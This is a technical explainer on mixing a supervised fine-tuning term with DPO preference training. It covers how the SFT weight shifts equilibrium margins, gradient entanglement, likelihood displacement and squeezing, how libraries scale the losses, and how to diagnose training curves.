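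Let Δ be the policy's log-odds for A, that is, log π(A) − log π(B). The policy's probability for A is then σ(Δ), and because the reference is even, the preference margin of A over B is βΔ. Averaging the combined loss over all pairs and setting its derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives

$$\underbrace{\beta\big(\sigma(\beta\Delta) - 0.6\big)}_{\text{DPO}} \;+\; \underbrace{\alpha\big(\sigma(\Delta) - 0.6\big)}_{\text{SFT}} \;=\; 0$$

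The SFT part is zero when σ(Δ) = 0.6, so the policy writes A 60% of the time and Δ = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. The DPO part is zero when σ(βΔ) = 0.6, so βΔ ≈ 0.41 and Δ ≈ 4.05, ten times its value in the SFT case. The 60% is the share of responses that should be A in the SFT part, but the probability that a rater prefers A in the DPO part.

For positive α the equation has no simple closed solution, but solving it numerically gives these endpoints:

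| Training | Log-odds of A | Probability of A | Preference margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 4.05 | 98.3% | 0.41 |
| DPO with α = 0.01 | 2.67 | 93.5% | 0.27 |
| DPO with α = 0.1 | 0.76 | 68.1% | 0.08 |
| DPO with α = 1 | 0.44 | 60.9% | 0.04 |
| SFT alone | 0.41 | 60.0% | 0.04 |

An SFT weight of 0.1 removes about four fifths of the margin that DPO would have reached. At a weight of 1, the result is almost the same as with SFT alone. Both losses at first raise A from 50% to 60%, but after that the SFT term pulls the policy back.

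A small weight has such a large effect because the DPO loss is very flat between the two endpoints. Moving from DPO's endpoint to SFT's raises the average DPO loss by only 0.016, from 0.673 to 0.689, but lowers the average SFT loss from 1.64 to 0.67. The SFT loss is high at DPO's endpoint because the policy there gives B a probability of 1.7%, while raters chose B in 40% of pairs.

DPO alone converges to the KL-constrained optimum, where dividing the reward difference by β amplifies the raters' split. Slocum and colleagues describe this as raising the raters' preferences to the power 1/β. Here, with a 60/40 split and β = 0.1, the odds become (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1.

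Xu and colleagues derived the same endpoint for a dataset with some wrong labels and tested it by flipping 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels. The final gap between the two log-probabilities fell from 1,041 with clean labels to 114, 97 and 64, while the formula predicts 29, 22 and 14. Disagreement limited DPO's gap in roughly the predicted proportions, but the gaps were about four times as large as predicted. The log-odds in the 60/40 table are therefore a better guide to direction and relative size than to the values a real run would reach.

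Whether the smaller gap is a drawback depends on why raters disagree. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that a model should match the split in human preferences. They regard amplification like that from 60% to 98% as a bias, and call its extreme form "preference collapse". By their standard, the SFT term corrects DPO in this example. That seems right for matters of taste, but if the 40% are mostly labelling mistakes, the SFT term trains the policy to repeat them. Slocum and colleagues, who also want more diverse outputs, accept that favouring the majority can help with noisy labels, as a majority vote does.

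In this example, developers who want a 60/40 policy can raise β to 1 in DPO instead of adding an SFT term. This gives the same endpoint and keeps the reference in the objective.

### When the reference already favours A

Suppose the reference gives A a probability of 80% instead of 50%, with everything else unchanged. Its log-odds for A are then ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so the preference margin in the DPO part of the equation changes from βΔ to β(Δ − 1.39). The SFT part stays the same because it does not involve the reference.

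| Training | Probability of A | Preference margin |
|---|---|---|
| None (the reference) | 80.0% | 0 |
| DPO alone | 99.6% | +0.41 |
| DPO with α = 0.01 | 98.0% | +0.25 |
| DPO with α = 0.1 | 71.2% | −0.05 |
| DPO with α = 1 | 61.2% | −0.09 |

At the two larger weights, the SFT term lowers A's probability below its starting value. The preference margin turns negative, although most raters prefer A and A is still the more likely response. Ranking accuracy stays at 60%, the share of pairs in which A wins. Reward accuracy drops from 60% under plain DPO to 40%, because the implicit rewards are in the right order only for the pairs that B wins.

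The weight at which the sign changes has a simple formula. Setting Δ to the reference's log-odds in the equation gives

$$\alpha = \frac{\beta\,(p - \tfrac12)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A) - p}$$

where p is now the share of comparisons that A wins. With the numbers above, this is 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.05. The reversal only happens if the reference's probability for A is higher than p.

The reversal also depends on where the pairs come from. If the reference itself wrote both responses independently, A would appear twice in many pairs. With those pairs included, A would make up 83.2% of the chosen responses, so the SFT term would raise A above 80% instead of lowering it. Zhang and Ranganath's formula implies this for any pair of responses sampled this way, as long as most raters prefer A. Developers often discard identical pairs, as Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) did in *ORPO*, and that would bring the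 reversal back for very short answers. With longer text, A and B are better understood as kinds of response, such as formal and informal, and a pair of two different formal responses would not be discarded. The reversal is therefore a greater risk when the pairs come from other models or human writers, whose mix of responses can differ from the reference's.

### When A always wins

If A wins every comparison and nothing is shared, the SFT term does not interfere. Replacing 0.6 with 1 in the equation makes both parts negative at every finite Δ, so both losses keep raising A's log-odds. At a 50/50 start with β = 0.1 and α = 1, the SFT term contributes ten times as much to this increase as DPO does, so the gap widens faster than it would under DPO alone. The SFT term's contribution shrinks as B becomes rare.

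So the gap can shrink only if preferences are mixed or responses share parameters. Preferences can be mixed even when raters agree. Suppose raters always prefer A to B and B to C, and the dataset contains both comparisons equally often. B is then rejected in one pair and chosen in the other. The SFT target is 50% A and 50% B, although A beats B every time. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, the log-odds between A and B settle at about 0.10, whereas under DPO alone they would grow without limit.

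Many preference datasets contain only one comparison for each prompt. If a model had a separate score for every response, there would be no mixture in these datasets, and the SFT term could only help. But real language models use the same parameters for all their responses, so training on a chosen response also changes the probability of the rejected response.

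## How can raising the chosen response raise the rejected one more?

The model uses the same parameters for both responses, so a training step that makes the chosen response more probable often makes a similar rejected response more probable too. If the rejected log-probability rises by more than the chosen one, the preference margin shrinks.

### The condition on the two gradients

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities. Each is a vector with one entry per parameter and points in the direction that raises its response's log-probability fastest. A small step changes a log-probability by roughly the inner product of its gradient and the step. The inner product ⟨a, b⟩ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, which equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them.

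With learning rate η, the SFT term moves the parameters by $\eta\alpha\, g_w$. To first order, the two log-probabilities change by

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx \eta\alpha\,\lVert g_w\rVert^2, \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx \eta\alpha\,\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$$

The gap between them shrinks exactly when

$$\langle g_w, g_l\rangle > \lVert g_w\rVert^2$$

The reference model is frozen, so the preference margin shrinks under the same condition. Dividing both sides by the product of the two gradients' lengths shows that this condition is equivalent to the cosine exceeding $\|g_w\| / \|g_l\|$. A cosine is at most 1, so the gap can shrink only if the rejected gradient is longer than the chosen one.

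Suppose $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (1.2, 0.9)$, so their lengths are 1 and 1.5 and their cosine is 0.8. Their inner product is 1.2, which is more than $\|g_w\|^2 = 1$. The table shows the changes, in units of the step size, for a step along $g_w$, as in SFT, and for a step along $g_w - g_l$, as in DPO.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT step | +1 | +1.2 | −0.2 |
| DPO step | −0.2 | −1.05 | +0.85 |

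The SFT step raises the chosen response, but it raises the rejected one more. If the cosine were 0.6, the inner product would be 0.9 and the gap would widen by 0.1.

The DPO step lowers the chosen response by 0.2, the same amount by which the SFT step narrows the gap. This holds for any pair of gradients. A DPO step changes the chosen log-probability by

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx \eta\beta\sigma(-m)\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big)$$

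The same bracket determines how an SFT step changes the gap, because both effects are the inner product of $g_w$ with $g_w - g_l$, and the order of the vectors doesn't affect an inner product.

So DPO lowers the chosen response's likelihood on exactly those pairs where the SFT term, by itself, narrows the margin. People add the term to prevent this drop, which is called likelihood displacement. Whether the combined step still widens the margin depends on the SFT weight. On pairs where DPO already raises the chosen response's likelihood, the SFT term helps widen the margin but is less needed.

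Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), a different team from the Yuan, Yu and colleagues cited earlier, derive the DPO formula in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the same formula separately. The condition for the SFT step and its match with the DPO condition are inferred from these formulas, and neither paper states them.

### Gradient entanglement

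Each response's change depends on the other's gradient, which Yuan and colleagues call "gradient entanglement". A small DPO step never narrows the gap, because it changes the gap in proportion to the squared length of $g_w - g_l$. The gap can widen in three ways. The last column of the table adds the effect of an SFT step.

| Inner product of the gradients | DPO step | SFT step |
|---|---|---|
| Below both squared lengths | Chosen rises, rejected falls | Gap widens |
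| Above $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, below $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ | Both fall, rejected by more | Gap narrows |
| Above $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$, below $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ | Both rise, chosen by more | Gap widens |

They also cover losses that weight the two gradients differently. If the step is $d_w g_w - d_l g_l$, the chosen response rises when the inner product is below $(d_w/d_l)\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, and the rejected response falls when it is below $(d_l/d_w)\lVert g_l\rVert^2$. An SFT term increases $d_w$ and leaves $d_l$ unchanged, which makes it easier for the chosen response to rise and harder for the rejected one to fall. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, the ratio $d_w/d_l$ is 21 at the start of training. In the example, the rejected response rises because the inner product is 1.2, well above the threshold of 2.25/21, or about 0.11.

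In experiments on TL;DR, a dataset of human comparisons between summaries, Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B with DPO and eight other losses. Under DPO, the chosen and rejected log-probabilities moved up and down together in each model, tending to rise in Mistral and fall in Llama. When the loss included an SFT term with a weight of 1, the chosen log-probability rose consistently, as the formula predicts.

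The cosine between the chosen and rejected gradients was mostly between 0.8 and 0.9. At 0.85, the SFT step narrows the gap when the rejected gradient is more than about 18% longer than the chosen one. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected gradient was often longer, so the reversal is plausible on ordinary data. They don't report how many pairs met the condition, so we can't tell from their measurements how common the reversal is.

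### What training on one response does to similar ones

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how a training step on one response changes the model's probabilities for others. They split the change into three factors:

- the push that the loss gives to the model's scores for each token;
- a measure of how strongly a change at the trained text carries over to the observed text;
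- the current probabilities at the observed text, which determine how a change in scores affects log-probabilities.

When the trained response is the chosen one and the observed response is the rejected one, the product of these factors is the inner product of $g_w$ and $g_l$. In a simple case, training a handwritten-digit classifier on an image of a 4 also makes it more likely to read a 9 as a 4, because the images look similar.

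To test this on language models, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 examples from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback. They tracked the log-probabilities of several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. During SFT on the chosen responses, the average log-probability of those responses rose from about −130 to −90 in one run. The log-probability of the rejected responses rose slightly at first and then fell, although the models weren't trained on them. The same happened with rewordings of the chosen responses and with unrelated English sentences. The log-probability of randomly shuffled versions of the chosen responses fell from the start.

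Ren and Sutherland explain the rise and fall in the probability of similar responses by two opposing effects. Training on the chosen response makes similar responses more likely, but it also lowers the probability of every other response, because probabilities must sum to one. As the model learns the chosen response, the gradient from that response shrinks and the upward effect weakens, until the downward effect is larger.

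In these runs the rejected responses gained much less than the chosen ones, so the average gap widened. That is evidence against reversal on the average pair, but the rejected response could still have gained more in many individual pairs.

In other experiments, the two responses moved more closely together. Hong and colleagues trained OPT-350M, a small open model, only on the chosen responses in HH-RLHF. The chosen and rejected log-probabilities rose together, and the rejected ones were sometimes higher. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares SFT and DPO on Ministral-8B with the same data and training budget. SFT raised ranking accuracy only slightly on two legal test sets, from 56.8% to 60.3% on one (a net gain of 13 pairs out of 373) and from 56.4% to 58.3% on the other (3 out of 156). DPO reached 72.7% and 91.7%.

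### The squeezing effect

DPO also lowers the probability of the rejected response, and this can lower the probability of the chosen response too. Suppose a model chooses between four options at one position. The table shows one large step that lowers the rejected option and omits the half of the DPO gradient that raises the chosen one.

| | Most probable option | Chosen | Another option | Rejected |
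|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| After | 89.3% | 5.5% | 4.9% | 0.2% |

The rejected option started at only 1%, so most of the probability gained by the most probable option, more than 9 percentage points, came from the other two. The step raises the score of each remaining option in proportion to its current probability. The 80% option's score therefore rises eight times as much as the 10% option's, which shifts probability from the 10% option to the 80% option. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple classifier that the probability of the rejected option always falls and that of the most probable remaining option always rises. The effect is stronger when the rejected option is already unlikely or the distribution is already concentrated on a few options.

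In a full DPO step at a single position, the half of the update that raises the chosen option cancels the squeezing. Once the chosen and rejected responses diverge, their tokens have different contexts, so the cancellation is incomplete. Ren and Sutherland leave the exact interaction between the two halves to later work.

Their DPO runs fit this account. Almost every response they tracked lost probability, including the chosen ones, but the log-probability of the model's top token, summed over positions, rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data). They computed each top token from the preceding text of the chosen response, so together the tokens need not form a good answer. Running SFT for longer before DPO made the probabilities of the other responses fall faster.

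Ren and Sutherland then tested the supposed cause by including the rejected responses in the SFT stage, so that they were more probable when DPO began, and the squeezing weakened. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model to the baseline 69% of the time, and Claude 60% of the time. Yan and colleagues saw a similar dependence on starting probability in their small network, where displacement was mild when the chosen and rejected responses both started at 12% instead of 2%.

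Later work repeats the main observations. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows that chosen and rejected responses both become less likely in Pythia-410M, while outputs that were already likely gain probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) links squeezing in models that handle images to "easy negatives", which are rejected responses that already have low probability under the model.

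When one option dominates, as in the earlier example with an absent response at 90%, an SFT step can raise both the chosen and rejected options, but the chosen option still gains more. The gap can narrow only if the responses have more in common.

### Which pairs are at risk

A response's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so different parts of a pair can have opposite effects on the gap.

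**At the token where the responses diverge**, both responses have the same context. If training changes only the model's last layer, an SFT step widens the gap at this token in proportion to $1 - p_w + p_l$, where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens. This quantity can't be negative, so in this simplified model, an SFT step on "blue" after "The sky is" can't raise "green" more than "blue".

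Training the whole network weakens that guarantee, because the step also changes the internal representation of the prompt. In the one-token experiments by Razin and colleagues, DPO made the chosen answer "No" less likely when the rejected answer was "Never". If the first-order approximation holds, an SFT step would have narrowed the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected answers whenever a DPO step lowered the chosen answer's probability.

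An SFT step can raise the rejected response more when the two responses share text after the point where they differ. Suppose the chosen response is "It has a positive sentiment" and the rejected one is "It has a negative sentiment". The model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "positive" and 0.6 after "negative", with one alternative word in each case. The gradients of the log-probability of "sentiment" with respect to the scores of "sentiment" and the alternative are (0.1, −0.1) in the chosen response and (0.4, −0.4) in the rejected one. They point in the same direction, but the rejected one is four times as long. If score changes carry over fully between the contexts, an SFT step raises the word's log-probability by 0.02 in the chosen response and 0.08 in the rejected one.

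At the diverging token, with "positive" and "negative" at 50% each, the same step widens the gap by 1. Each later token like "sentiment" narrows it by 0.06, so 17 of them reverse the total if we ignore effects between positions. Long responses that share a lot of text after the diverging token are therefore at greater risk of a narrower gap overall than short ones.

Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of text shared by both responses by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the cosine similarity between their gradients soon became negative, and DPO raised the probability of the chosen response. When they added identical words after the label, the cosine similarity became positive and the probability of the chosen response fell, with a larger fall when the added text was longer. The gradients for the tokens "positive"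 and "negative" pointed in partly opposite directions, while those for some of the identical words were almost the same.

When the chosen and rejected responses share an opening, such as "The capital of France is", its log-probability cancels out of the gap between them, but an SFT step on the opening also changes parameters that affect the endings. Yuan and colleagues' algebra implies that the effect of a long opening can outweigh the contrast at a single differing token. This effect can favour either ending, so a shared opening can, but need not, cause SFT to raise the rejected response more than the chosen one.

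When the two responses are near-duplicates, their gradients differ by a small vector $d = g_l - g_w$. The SFT term changes the gap in proportion to $-\langle g_w, d\rangle$, while DPO widens it in proportion to $\lVert d\rVert^2$. Halving $d$ therefore halves the SFT effect but cuts the DPO effect to a quarter. The more alike the responses are, the more the SFT term determines whether the gap widens or narrows.

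In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, training on ChatGPT's rewording of a response affected other ChatGPT text, whatever its meaning, more than it affected the original response. Two answers from the same writer or model can therefore have similar gradients even if only one is correct.

The rejected response rises more only if its gradient is both similar to the chosen response's gradient and longer. Improbable tokens tend to have longer gradients, and a longer response adds together more token gradients. SFT before DPO may increase the risk because it makes the chosen response more probable, which shortens its gradient. The risk is low if the two gradients have little in common, or if the model already predicts the rejected response well and its gradient is the shorter of the two.

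### Other pairs, the optimiser and changing gradients

Real training averages over many pairs. An SFT step on the whole dataset moves the parameters along the average of all the chosen gradients, so a pair's own chosen response is only one influence on its gap. The gap can therefore narrow for a pair that does not meet the condition, or widen for one that does. Ren and Sutherland found that during SFT, the model became steadily more likely to answer one training prompt with the chosen response to another.

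Xu and colleagues derive the corresponding formula for DPO. A pair with a large margin has little weight in the DPO gradient, so its margin changes mostly through updates on pairs with low margins. If the gradients of those pairs conflict with its own, its margin can fall under DPO alone. To fit their theory to real runs, Xu and colleagues had to reduce β to between 1/4.4 and 1/1.9 of its actual value, which they attribute to interference between pairs. This interference might average out in a diverse dataset, but that is less likely with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, because its gradients lie in a shared low-dimensional space.

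The optimiser also affects which response rises more. Most developers use Adam, which scales the step for each parameter separately and carries over part of earlier steps. With many parameters, Adam can change whether the margin grows or shrinks, although Xu and colleagues treat it as changing only how fast the margin moves. For example, if $g_w$ = (1, 1) and $g_l$ = (3, −0.5), a plain SFT step raises the chosen response by 2 and the rejected one by 2.5. If Adam cuts the first parameter's step to a quarter, the increases become 1.25 and 0.25, so the margin grows instead of shrinking.

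Finally, the gradients change during training. Ren and Sutherland assume that one response's relative influence on others stays fairly stable, and their indirect measurements on language models support this. But the rejected responses in their SFT runs first rose and then fell, so the net effect can still reverse. The first-order approximation can also fail within a run. In Yuan and colleagues' sentiment experiments with shared endings, the chosen response fell even though the measured gradients did not meet the condition for a fall. They suggest that the approximation was too loose in this case.

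## How much weight is too much, and how does it show during training?

An SFT step narrows the gap between the chosen and rejected responses only when the rejected response's gradient is longer than the chosen one's and points in a similar direction. On those pairs, the SFT weight determines whether the combined SFT and DPO step still widens the gap. But the same weight can be hundreds of times stronger in one codebase than in another.

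### Summed and averaged losses

With β = 0.1, DPO's coefficient on the chosen response's gradient starts at 0.05. An SFT weight of 1 adds 20 times as much if the code sums the SFT loss over tokens, but a tenth as much if it averages the loss over 200 tokens. Dividing the weight for an averaged loss by the number of tokens gives the equivalent weight for a summed loss.

Cho and colleagues warn that with β = 0.1 and α = 1, the SFT term pushes up the chosen response's likelihood at least ten times as strongly as DPO does. This is true when the SFT loss is summed over tokens, but not when it is averaged over the tokens of a long response.

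Implementations also differ in how they average the SFT loss. Some average within each response, so a 20-token response gets an SFT coefficient of 0.05 and a 1,000-token response gets 0.001. Short responses then face much more interference than long ones. Others average over all the tokens in a batch. If the batch contains only those two responses, their mean length is 510 tokens and both get a coefficient of about 0.002.

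If the DPO loss is also length-normalised, the lengths roughly cancel, and an averaged SFT loss with a weight of 1 is again about 20 times as strong as DPO at β = 0.1. Recipes that normalise often compensate with a larger β. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists β = 2.5 in its settings for SimPO, which normalises.

Switching from summed to averaged losses can change the weight of SFT relative to DPO, even when a trainer applies the same setting to both. The commercial trainer described in Baseten's *loss functions* guide sums by default and rejects any step that mixes summed and averaged gradients. If the developer switches to averaging, the trainer divides the SFT loss by the number of tokens but the DPO loss by the number of pairs. For eight pairs with 200-token chosen responses, it divides the SFT loss by 1,600 and the DPO loss by 8, so the switch makes the SFT term 200 times weaker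 relative to DPO.

### What the libraries do

Developers used to set the SFT weight in TRL with a parameter called `rpo_alpha`. Hugging Face deprecated it, planned its removal for version 0.29.0, and told users to add `"sft"` to the list of loss types with the old value as its weight. The current documentation covers only this newer method. If a developer lists several losses without weights, each gets a weight of 1, so adding `"sft"` without setting any weights means α = 1.

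Together AI, which sells fine-tuning as a service, still uses the older name, `rpo_alpha`. According to its *Preference fine-tuning* guide, the default is 0, so a standard job has no SFT term. Length normalisation of the DPO loss is also off by default.

The open-source library ms-swift accepts both `rpo_alpha` and a weighted list of losses. Its *RLHF* guide presents the SFT term as an option for more stable training and gives no default weight. In version 2, the default weight was 1, according to Swift's *Human Preference Alignment Training Documentation*, although the sample script there used 0.1, so developers who ran DPO in that version without setting the parameter were training with an SFT term. The current version still adds an SFT term to SimPO by default, weighted by `cpo_alpha`, and users have to set this to 0 to get the original method.

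Hugging Face, Together AI and Swift do not state in these guides whether their SFT loss is a sum or an average. Hugging Face does state that the log-likelihoods in the DPO loss are sums. The SFT loss seems more likely to be an average, at least in TRL and ms-swift, because both build on PyTorch, whose standard cross-entropy function averages over tokens by default.

The first logged loss shows whether the code averages or sums the SFT loss over tokens. Before any update, the DPO loss is 0.693 on every pair, so anything above that is the weighted SFT loss. If α = 1 and the chosen responses have 200 tokens with a probability of about 0.7 each, the first loss will be near 1.05 if the code averages and near 72 if it sums.

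The effect of Hugging Face's ready-made settings depends on whether the code sums or averages the SFT loss over tokens. The settings for Pang and colleagues' method match the original only if the code averages. The settings for Liu and colleagues' method combine an SFT weight of 0.005 with β = 0.01, which makes DPO's starting coefficient 0.005 as well. If the code sums, SFT and DPO therefore contribute equally to the chosen response at the start. If it averages over 200 tokens, the SFT term contributes only 0.5% as much as DPO.

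### Why equal losses do not mean equal gradients

The two losses can have similar values but gradients of very different sizes, so matching their values is a poor way to choose α. The DPO loss starts at 0.693 for every β, while its coefficient starts at β/2, which is 0.05 for β = 0.1 and 0.005 for β = 0.01. An averaged SFT loss is also 0.693 if every token in the chosen response has a probability of 0.5. With 200 tokens and α = 1, the two losses are then equal, but DPO's coefficient is ten times the SFT coefficient at β = 0.1 and the same size at β = 0.01.

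The SFT gradient can be larger than the DPO gradient even when their coefficients are equal. The SFT coefficient multiplies $g_w$, the gradient of the chosen log-probability, while the DPO coefficient multiplies $g_w - g_l$, where $g_l$ is the gradient of the rejected log-probability. This difference is short when the two responses are similar. If $g_w$ and $g_l$ have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.85, within the range that Yuan and colleagues measured, the difference is 0.55 times as long as $g_w$. A summed SFT weight of 0.05 would then match DPO's starting coefficient, but the SFT gradient would be 1.8 times as long as the DPO gradient.

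Cho and colleagues chose the weight α by comparing loss values. They mapped the combined loss for every pair of chosen and rejected probabilities, using a reference that assigns probability 0.4 to the chosen response and 0.1 to the rejected one. At α = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the map looked much like plain DPO's. They preferred the map at α = 1. At α = 10, they found that the SFT term pulled the policy far from the reference.

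A calculation with β = 0.1 shows why the small weights made little difference. Cutting the rejected probability from 0.1 to 0.001 lowers the DPO loss by 0.20. Raising the chosen probability from 0.4 to 0.9 lowers the DPO loss by only 0.04, but lowers the SFT loss by 0.81. Raising the chosen probability therefore reduces the combined loss more only if the SFT weight α is above about 0.2.

These maps treat the two probabilities as independent, so raising the chosen response's probability can't raise the rejected one's. They show how much weight the SFT term needs to keep the chosen response's probability from falling, but not how much weight would shrink the margin.

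### The window for the SFT weight

The earlier two-gradient example does include this side effect. There, an SFT step changes the chosen and rejected log-probabilities by +1 and +1.2, and a DPO step changes them by −0.2 and −1.05. With summed losses, a combined step changes them, in units of the learning rate, by

$$\text{chosen: } \alpha - 0.2\,\beta\sigma(-m), \qquad \text{rejected: } 1.2\,\alpha - 1.05\,\beta\sigma(-m)$$

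and the gap between them by

$$0.85\,\beta\sigma(-m) - 0.2\,\alpha$$

At the start, βσ(−m) = 0.05. The SFT term stops the chosen response's probability from falling once α is above 0.01, and the gap between the chosen and rejected responses still grows as long as α is below about 0.21. The table gives the changes at the first step and the margin at which each run settles.

| SFT weight (summed) | Chosen | Rejected | Gap | Resting margin |
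|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0100 | −0.0525 | +0.0425 | none, keeps growing |
| 0.02 | +0.0100 | −0.0285 | +0.0385 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | +0.0900 | +0.0675 | +0.0225 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | +0.1900 | +0.1875 | +0.0025 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | +0.2900 | +0.3075 | −0.0175 | −0.9 |
| 1 | +0.9900 | +1.1475 | −0.1575 | none, keeps falling |

The margins settle because DPO's coefficient shrinks as the margin grows, while α stays fixed. Both bounds of the window shrink in proportion to σ(−m). At a margin of 2, the window is about 0.002 to 0.05, and at a margin of 3 it is about 0.001 to 0.02. A weight that is safe at the start of a run can therefore become too large later.

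With α = 0.02, for example, the log-probability of the chosen response rises at first and that of the rejected response falls. When the margin reaches about 1.2, the rejected log-probability also begins to rise, though more slowly than the chosen one. At a margin of 3.0, the two rise at the same speed, so the gap stops growing. An upturn in the rejected log-probability is therefore an early sign that the SFT term is getting stronger relative to DPO.

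### The resting margin

For any pair, let

$$a = \lVert g_w - g_l\rVert^2, \qquad b = \langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \lVert g_w\rVert^2$$

Here a measures how fast DPO widens the gap, and b measures how fast the SFT term narrows it. The gap changes in proportion to βσ(−m)a − αb. Setting this to zero gives the resting margin:

$$\sigma(-m^*) = \frac{\alpha b}{\beta a}, \qquad m^* = \ln\!\Big(\frac{\beta a}{\alpha b} - 1\Big)$$

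When the margin is below m\*, DPO's part is larger and the margin rises. When the margin is above m\*, the SFT part is larger and the margin falls, so it returns to m\* from either side. In the example, a = 0.85 and b = 0.2.

The margin has no resting point in two cases. If b is zero or negative, the SFT step doesn't reduce the margin, so it keeps growing. If αb is at least βa, the margin keeps falling, because DPO's coefficient can't exceed β however negative the margin becomes. In the example, αb reaches βa at α = 0.1 × 0.85 / 0.2 = 0.425. The resting margin is positive only when α is below half that value, which is also the upper bound of the window at the start of training.

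The formula contains α and β only as a ratio, so an SFT weight means little without its β. Together AI gives a useful range for β of 0.05 to 0.9. Across that range, the largest SFT weight that still lets the example's margin grow at the start of training rises from 0.11 to 1.9.

Whether the SFT loss is averaged or summed over tokens matters just as much. On a 200-token response, a weight of 1 on the averaged loss equals a weight of 0.005 on the summed loss. In the example, that weight is too small to stop the chosen response's likelihood from falling at first, but the likelihood begins to rise once the margin reaches about 1.1. The margin settles at 4.4, where the DPO loss is only 0.012, so the interference hardly matters. A weight of 1 on the summed loss would make the margin fall from the first step.

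These numbers were calculated with the two gradients held fixed, but the gradients change in real training. At the resting margin, both log-probabilities rise at the same speed, which can't last because neither can go above zero. $g_w$ also gets shorter as the model learns the chosen response. In the example with α = 0.1, halving its length lowers the resting margin from 1.2 to 1.0, while cutting it to a tenth raises the margin to 2.9. A real run is therefore more likely to have a drifting plateau than a fixed resting point.

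The example also uses plain gradient steps, in which a larger SFT weight leaves DPO's contribution to the step unchanged. By default, Hugging Face's trainer uses the AdamW optimiser and scales the combined gradient down whenever its length exceeds 1. If the SFT gradient has length 20 and the DPO gradient has length 1, this clipping shrinks both about twentyfold. AdamW has a similar effect because it keeps the typical step size roughly constant regardless of gradient size. A large SFT weight can therefore make DPO slower to separate chosen from rejected responses, even on pairs where the two losses agree.

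### A diagnostic procedure

Developers do not need to know a and b for every pair, because they can measure the interference directly:

1. Check the units of the SFT loss from the first logged value, as described above.
2. Set aside a few hundred preference pairs. At regular intervals, record the log-probabilities of both responses under the policy, and compute the margin, reward accuracy and ranking accuracy. Log the DPO loss and the unweighted SFT loss separately.
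3. On a fixed batch of training pairs, compute the gradient of the DPO loss and the gradient of the weighted SFT loss in two separate passes. Record the length of each and the cosine between them.
4. Repeat the run with α = 0 and with the SFT loss alone, using the same data, order and learning rate.

Step 3 gives the bounds of the window for the current point in training. Let D and S be the lengths of the DPO gradient and the weighted SFT gradient, and c their cosine. For a small plain gradient step,

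$$\text{the DPO loss falls if } D > -c\,S, \qquad \text{the SFT loss falls if } S > -c\,D$$

If c is zero or positive, both losses fall at any weight. If c is negative, the SFT term cancels a fraction −cS/D of DPO's progress.

In the two-gradient example with α = 0.1, the lengths at the start are D = 0.046 and S = 0.1, and the cosine c is −0.22. The SFT term therefore cancels about 47% of DPO's progress. The upper bound of the window is α divided by that fraction, 0.1/0.47 ≈ 0.21. The lower bound is α times −cD/S, which is 0.01. The upper bound is always 1/c² times the lower one, a factor of 21 here. At a cosine of −0.9, the factor would be only 1.2, so only a narrow range of weights would protect the chosen response while letting the margin grow.

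On a batch, these conditions apply to the average losses and include how pairs affect one another. They are only approximate for Adam, whose steps don't follow the gradient's direction exactly, and the cosine is noisy when the batch is small. The held-out curves from step 2 show whether the prediction was right.

Training tools already log some of these measurements. Hugging Face records the log-probabilities and implicit rewards of both responses, the reward margin and reward accuracy. It records only one gradient norm, for the combined loss, so measuring the separate gradients requires custom code, as does measuring ranking accuracy. Together AI reports reward accuracy, the log-probabilities of both responses and the KL divergence from the reference model.

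Some of these metrics are easy to misread. Hugging Face describes the logged log-probability as an average over the response's tokens, although the DPO loss uses sums. For a 200-token response, a value near −71 is a sum and one near −0.36 is an average. Reward accuracy counts only pairs in which the chosen reward is strictly higher. All rewards are zero before the first update, so accuracy starts near 0%, and a jump to around 50% is not evidence of learning.

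Developers can do the SFT-only run in TRL by listing `"sft"` as the only loss, and they still see reward curves for both responses. β then has no effect on training but still multiplies the logged rewards. This confused Kathi, who reported in *DPOConfig*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, that a higher β gave higher chosen rewards but did not noticeably change the models' outputs. Dividing the logged margins by β makes runs with different values of β comparable.

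### Reading the curves

The log-probabilities of the two responses, plotted separately, distinguish the main cases.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Closest control run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy training | level or rising | falling, or rising more slowly | growing | α = 0 for the margin |
| Plain displacement | falling | falling faster | growing | α = 0 for all curves |
| SFT dominance | rising | rising about as fast, or faster | flat or shrinking | SFT alone for all curves |

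In healthy training, the margin on held-out pairs should grow nearly as much as it does with α = 0, while the chosen log-probability stays higher. The margin is unlikely to match exactly, because the SFT term usually reduces it somewhat. Ranking accuracy may barely change even in a good run, since DPO often fails to correct misranked pairs.

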